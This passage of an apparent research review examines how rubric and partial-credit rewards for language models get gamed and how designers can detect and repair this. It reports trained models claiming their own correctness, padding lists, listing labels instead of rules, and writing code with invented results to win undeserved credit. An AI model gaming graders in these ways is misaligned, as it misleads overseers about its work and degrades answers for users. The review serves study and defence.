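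An external test suggests that the answers did get worse. On 1,000 HealthBench questions marked by GPT-4.1, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

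Wang and colleagues found a cruder version of the problem. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on answers from a larger model that was given the rubric and told to maximise the score. They then trained the models with rubric rewards on RubricHub's science questions, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the answers for describing their own correctness or compliance. One answer received full marks without giving the derivation that the question asked for. It included the claim that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria.

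To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues had the same judge mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text. The average score over all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In a separate run, the model learned to write outlines whose bullet points were instructions to the reader to "discuss" or "provide" something. Marking those answers again lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362.

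These faults also waste training. In the first run, all eight answers to 41.2% of the questions earned full marks, so their scores no longer distinguished them.

The same rubric reward did much less harm after a different first stage. When the smaller model learned to match the larger model's word probabilities on the smaller model's own answers, instead of copying finished answers, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its later answers. Its average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but with so few answers flagged, it could hardly have fallen further. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o-mini strictly marked every answer to a set of held-out questions. The seven-billion-parameter models scored 0.829 after matching probabilities and 0.815 after copying answers, so the difference in final quality may be much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

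### Rubrics that favour worse answers

If a rubric leaves something out, a more accurate judge still won't score it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to correctness or to avoiding something. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

They then compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without one. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. When judging without a rubric, the panel was instructed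 to count false claims and mark down long lists with several errors, so it was bound to penalize padded answers. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but judges with other instructions might have found a smaller loss.

Negative criteria help only with faults that someone foresees. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) sorts failures of rubric rewards by type. The largest category, at 33%, is wrong or unsafe content that no criterion covers. In one case, an answer listed a medical code as the principal diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid for that code, but it still met all four criteria because the rubric required only that the code appear.

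Adding up the scores can also cause problems, because points from easy criteria can make up for failing a hard one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical questions. It trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using RubricHub's weighted sums, with Doubao-mini as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then marked the model's answers for *coverage*, using HealthBench's criteria for each question, and for *appropriateness*, using separate criteria that physicians had agreed on. One appropriateness criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

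Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria.

The incentive was visible before training. Naming a relevant item in an untrained model's answer, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, and adding a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Neither change was larger than the one caused by a harmless paraphrase.

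The damage depended on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Judging without a rubric gave less consistent results. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on one such judge to measure real quality.

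Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found signs of the same trade inside the rubric score. They trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on chat questions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and sorted the criteria into five kinds. The total score kept rising while the score for conciseness steadily fell. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user requests, rose at first and then declined. Conciseness made up only a third of the weight for communication style, one of the less heavily weighted kinds, so the model could more than make up for those points on other criteria.

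### Remedies for the judge

The best-supported fix is a stronger judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical answers and 19.8% on science answers, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, switching to the stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Requiring several judges to agree before a criterion counts as met should be safer still, but Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation, and running a panel on every training answer would also cost more.

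Demanding quoted evidence makes empty claims easier to catch. In the regrading by Wang and colleagues, the new instructions alone lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422. A program that then removed credit for missing quotations, bare headings and similar non-answers lowered it further to 0.404. They didn't train a model on the stricter marking, so their results show that the judge could recognise these tricks, but not whether a model would find new ones. Requiring quotations also doesn't solve the grapefruit problem, because a false claim is easy to quote.

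For some rubric criteria, a program can decide the verdict instead of the judge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used this approach for questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a position, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. They tested the grader on answers built to fool it, with 250 of each type. Without the program, the grader gave undeserved credit 15.1% of the time to answers that never stated a conclusion and 21.2% of the time to deliberate attacks. With the program, these rates fell modestly, to 11.5% and 18.0%. They rose to 15.7% and 22.4% when the language model could see the correct value.

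### Remedies for the rubric

One way to stop easy criteria from making up for a missed hard one is to group them and give credit only when a response meets every criterion in the group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several versions of this method on the same medical questions.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
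| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

A *failure clause* cancels a group's credit if the answer has a named fault, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses, the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points in the check on untrained answers. But after training, the clauses raised appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score worked about as well as grouping and is simpler. None of the versions came near the untrained model's appropriateness.

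Grouping can also strengthen the incentive to guess. If the three criteria about the medicine form one group, leaving out the food earns nothing, while naming all three suspects earns 0.60 on average. With a failure clause for naming a wrong food, the best answer names only grapefruit and earns 0.30, so there is still no incentive to admit uncertainty.

Other rewards let one fault reduce or cancel credit for the whole answer. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed violation of certain criteria removes the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria. Yu and colleagues cancel all credit if an answer fails an essential criterion. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which trains customer-support agents, uses a softer penalty, multiplying the reward by 0.4 + 0.6(1 − v), where v measures violations. Earlier rewards had left many unsupported claims in the answers, partly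 because improving precision raised the reward only slightly when an answer covered few of the required points.

Full cancellation has the same weakness as replacing negative totals with zero, and in the medicine example it gives the same cutoffs. It discourages a model from guessing when it has a good answer, but not when it has a poor one.

### Random omission and balancing

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the rubric as written but ignore a random part of it at each training step. They score all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the answers stay comparable. This is meant to keep a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward every time.

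They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, as a check, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stricter judge, mark answers to different benchmarks. With no criteria omitted, the eight-billion-parameter model's score from Claude on medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. Omitting about half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

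The peaks hardly changed in medicine (31.2% and 31.5%) and rose by about two points in science. A developer who can occasionally run a stricter judge could therefore get much of the benefit by stopping earlier. Omitting 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than omitting none.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being omitted, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Omitting similar criteria together solves this, and Yang and colleagues found that it gave better results at every model size.

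Randomly omitting criteria doesn't remove the scheme's fault, because naming all three foods still has the highest expected reward. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, omission changes only the scale of each answer's average advantage over the others. It also makes the signal noisier for an answer that depends on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of narrow tricks.

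Xia and colleagues address the imbalance between kinds of criteria by applying GRPO's rescaling to each kind separately, then weighting all kinds equally. The table compares their method with random omission, using averages over steps 400 to 600 for the four-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
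| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Half the criteria omitted | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced kinds | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Balancing helped most in chat and science, where a few kinds of criteria held most of the weight. By the last step, it also produced chat answers 13% shorter than those from the weighted sum. The separate rescaling matters, because averaging the kinds equally without it scored only 64.8 on Arena-Hard, below the plain sum.

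The evidence on reweighting single criteria is mixed. In the medical test by Yang and colleagues, giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most produced a late score of 27.0%, compared with 28.2% without reweighting. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality. They report gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO on hard criteria in medicine and science.

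### How much rubric training gains

The table above shows large gains even for the plain weighted sum, including 19 points on both ResearchQA and HealthBench. Both benchmarks use rubrics much like those in training, so padding could account for part of the rise. GPQA Diamond is a better check because its multiple-choice science questions have known answers. The weighted sum raised the GPQA Diamond score by about 4 points, and the balanced version raised it by about 13.

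The gains vary considerably between studies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on RubricHub's medical questions, but the weighted sum raised its HealthBench score by only 6 points. The studies used different judges and different numbers of training steps. On MedQA, a medical exam with known answers, the score fell from 65.2% to 62.6% with the weighted sum but was 65.1% with rewritten groups. Writing improved most, rising from 49.2 to 64.6 on one benchmark.

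Yu and colleagues measured what a rubric adds when the final answer can already be checked. Their 30-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks of questions about images before training. They then trained it on each of three sets of questions. Training that checked only the final answer raised the average to between 76.4 and 77.4, and the full rubric method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2.

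Other kinds of training sometimes do better than a rubric reward. Fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers raised medical appropriateness to 66.3, above both the untrained model and every rubric reward in that comparison. But fine-tuning on science answers lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's GPQA Diamond score from 42.9% to 31.0%. In chat, Xia and colleagues got a late Arena-Hard score of 77.1 from a Bradley-Terry reward model alone, compared with 72.5 from their best rubric reward. Combining the two, after removing the part of the reward model's score that the rubric already predicted, gave 79.6. They didn't try this in science or medicine, where suitable reward models are not readily available.

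## Checking a partial-credit reward before and during training

A designer can find many faults in a partial-credit reward before training by working out on paper which reports score best, then running bad outputs through the grader. Other faults appear only once a model is optimising against the reward. Catching those requires measurements during training, at least one of which must be independent of the reward.

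### Testing the scheme on a grid of beliefs

Suppose a designer wants a list of every year with at least a 15% chance of being correct, most likely first. The proposed reward gives 1 point if the correct year comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and nothing if it comes lower, and subtracts 0.075 for each year listed. This penalty looks right because adding a second year raises the expected reward only if that year's probability exceeds 0.075/0.5, or 15%.

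For each belief on a grid, the test compares the honest list with the list that has the highest expected reward. With three candidate years and probabilities in steps of 10%, the grid has 66 beliefs. There are 16 possible lists, including the empty list and counting different orders as different lists, so a short program can compute all 1,056 expected rewards. The table shows four of the beliefs.

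| Belief in 1912, 1913, 1914 | Honest list | Expected reward | Best list | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1912 | 0.725 | 1912 | 0.725 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1912, 1913 | 0.550 | 1912, 1913 | 0.550 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1912, 1913, 1914 | 0.425 | 1912, 1913 | 0.500 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1912, 1913, 1914 | 0.325 | 1912, 1913 | 0.400 |

The best list is honest for 51 of the 66 beliefs. It is not honest for the other 15, in which all three years have a probability of at least 20%, because a third year incurs a penalty of 0.075 and can never earn credit. For example, if the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, a reader would see only two years and conclude that 1914 has less than a 15% chance, when its chance is 30%, the same as 1913's.

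A grid can also miss faults. With three years, the most likely one always has at least a one-third chance, so this grid never tests a case where the model should leave the list empty. If ten years are equally likely, each has a 10% chance, which is below 15%, yet the list with the highest expected reward (0.025) still names one of them. The grid should include some beliefs spread over many answers. If several answers can be right at once, it should also include beliefs in which they are right or wrong together, as in the "jaguar" search.

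To repair this reward, the designer can give 0.25 for third place and set each fee at 15% of the credit for its place. The best list is then honest for all 66 beliefs, and it is empty when the ten years are equally likely. The program should also record how much the honest list outscores the next best list. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, adding 1914 now raises the expected reward by only 0.0125, which training may be too noisy to detect. If the training algorithm rescales rewards, as GRPO does, the designer should repeat the test on the rescaled rewards.

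### Scoring outputs that deserve no credit

The grid test assumes a perfect grader. To test the real one, the designer can score some deliberately useless outputs on a sample of questions:

- an empty output, or one with only punctuation or a heading
- a constant answer, such as "0" or "no", to every question
- an exhaustive list of every plausible candidate
- one answer repeated many times, word for word and in different words
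- a vague answer that fits most cases, or several answers packed into one item

As with dummy programs, these outputs are a danger mainly on questions where real attempts score lower on average.

An empty output is also worth testing against the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one study, a language model judged mathematics answers as right or wrong, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. Empty outputs made up 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted.

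Hand-written cases cover only the tricks that someone thinks of. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program many altered inputs to find its mistakes, and Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to graders. Ray generated altered answers to simple tasks in arithmetic, tool calls and Python, for example by adding a contradictory result or writing the expected test outputs into a program. Each altered answer was labelled as correct or incorrect, then run through two graders, one with common bugs planted and one stricter. A wrong answer that only the buggy grader accepts reveals a bug in that grader.

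The buggy graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray chose both the bugs and the alterations, so these figures don't estimate how often real graders fail. The step-by-step repairs are more useful to a designer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong arithmetic answers accepted from 83% to 23%. For tool calls, checking the argument values made the largest difference, cutting the share from 75% to 37%.

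Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematics. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number somewhere in the text but had no proper final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the test answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. A designer who tightens a grader should also count how many correct answers it now rejects or can't read.

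Another method is to make a real output worse in a controlled way and check that its score falls. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this for a reward that trains search agents to cite their sources. Deleting the searches or citing a nonexistent source lowered the score on all 593 questions. Replacing a citation with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved failed to lower the score 4.3% of the time, or 6.7% when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of eight replacements.

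A stronger penalty for citing unretrieved passages reduced both figures to zero. With a larger set of penalties, the second figure rose to 3.4%, because the original output sometimes incurred one of the other penalties and the replacement avoided it. Designers should therefore rerun these tests whenever they add a term to the reward, even one meant to make it stricter.

For code, an automated attacker can search for wrong programs that pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found such a program for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

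### What to watch during training

Checks before training don't find everything. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run for AI agents in which the developers audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. One environment's feedback, for example, revealed the names of hidden tests.

The table lists some warning signs and their most likely meanings.

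| Sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Lists grow and a smaller share of the items is right | The model is padding |
| Average reward rises but the share of fully right outputs doesn't | The model is collecting partial credit with dummies or safe half-answers |
| Stated confidence moves towards 0% or 100% but accuracy doesn't change | The score isn't proper, or the algorithm's rescaling distorts it |
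| Nearly all outputs to a question earn the same reward | The reward no longer teaches the model anything |
| The training score rises but a stricter grader's score stalls or falls | The model is exploiting something that the training grader misses |

Longer lists are weak evidence that a model is gaming the reward, since it may have learned that a question has several right answers. What the designer counts also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain an access-control program's decisions by naming the features of each request that mattered. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could compute exactly which features mattered and score each explanation, mainly by F1. They trained the model on seven kinds of flawed grader and recorded this exact score alongside the grader's.

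One flawed grader checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that named every feature always passed. In two runs, features per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6 while the word count fell, so monitoring text length would have missed the padding. In the first run, the flawed grader's score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the exact score to 0.871 on average.

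A recall-only grader also led to padding. A grader that checked only the decision gave almost every output full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this without a model. They wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each grader preferred the worse of two. The "enough features" grader preferred the worse one in 21% of pairs, and the decision-only grader in 50%, no better than chance. For most of the graders that turned out harmless, the figure was below 5%. The test predicted the kind of damage better than its size. When they repeated the experiment with other software and models, the "enough features" grader lowered the exact score in all ten comparisons, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22.

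### A stricter grader kept out of training

A stricter grader need not use many more resources than the ordinary one. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for the rule behind the labels. A real rule might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. The ordinary grader checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing each train's label, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on.

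The stricter grader renames the trains and cars and applies the same answer again, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the tasks.

Models trained without checkable rewards produced none, but they differ from the others in many ways, so a training experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with an ordinary grader and one with a stricter grader. A gap between the two graders' scores opened midway through training and kept widening for the first model, but stayed near zero for the second. A designer who moves the stricter check into the reward, as they did, needs another check outside the reward to replace it.

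The outside grader should score outputs saved throughout the run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the start and end of training can lead developers to mistake when a shortcut became obvious for when it first emerged. A developer needs to know when it first emerged to choose a checkpoint to return to.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that some information about correctness must come from outside the training record. Suppose a grader accepts exactly the same answers in two worlds, but all of them are right in one world and some are wrong in the other. The rewards and the whole course of training are then the same in both, so no analysis of the training record can tell the two worlds apart. Reward can also rise while correctness falls. If a grader accepts 50% of answers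 and 10% of those are wrong, 45% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If it later accepts 60% and 30% of those are wrong, that figure drops to 42%.

Signs such as growing lists are still useful because the designer can interpret them using outside knowledge, for example that few patients have 40 plausible diagnoses. Checking a sample of the accepted answers by hand or with a more expensive grader gives more direct information. Moya and colleagues used the results of such checks to correct training, and in an experiment with a language model this reversed a fall in correctness.

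### How much harm a small error rate does

Experiments on grader errors seem to contradict one another. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and reversed the test results for every answer to randomly chosen questions. Reversing the results for 20% of questions lowered the score by less than one point on average, although a loss of 2.9 points is within the margin of error. Reversed results push training in exactly the wrong direction, so with one question in five reversed, the average push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal strength, which slows training but keeps it moving in the right direction.

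These errors occur independently each time, so the model can't learn to cause them. But real graders repeat the same mistakes. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a four-billion-parameter judging model, the best score in a single run was 0.704, compared with 0.900 with the real tests.

Repeated mistakes aren't always harmful, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a stricter set (about 105). Zhang registered the main analysis in advance. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, partly by accepting wrong programs. On held-out tasks, the model trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75 on that gap. In longer runs with two other small models, the share of credit going to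 wrong programs did not grow.

Only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones were verifiably wrong. Many of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the stricter tests. A gap between two graders can therefore overstate how often the more lenient one accepts wrong programs.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found far greater harm. They trained models on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted any output containing a chosen word. Accuracy improved but levelled off early when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct grader, according to figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey. The "python" model had learned to write code followed by an invented result instead of working out the answer.

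Their results for near misses are directly relevant to partial credit for numbers. When the grader accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the truth, nearly every output earned credit by about step 50 and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the truth caused fewer grading errors at the start but did more harm, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

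Undeserved credit seems to matter when one behaviour earns it on many questions. The word "python" earned it on every sum. Zhang's wrong programs each fitted the weak tests of a particular task, so a model that learns one of them gains nothing on other tasks. On the task that gave the most credit to wrong programs, all 55 of them were different.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea on a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. The grader accepted one wrong answer per problem in every condition, so its error rate stayed the same. Accuracy reached 97.4% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. It averaged 84.0% when all the problems shared the same one, though results varied widely between runs. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on every problem, and rejecting it makes that less likely. In another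 experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis for why the larger studies disagree, but it fits their results well. There is little evidence on larger models. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find more to exploit in the same tests.

For partial credit, the hypothesis implies that padding, vague answers and constant outputs are the most urgent faults to fix, because each can earn credit on almost every question. An isolated bad test or answer key is usually less urgent. When there are too many bad tests or keys to repair, a check that takes little compute can find the worst. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted which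 tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the undeserved credit.
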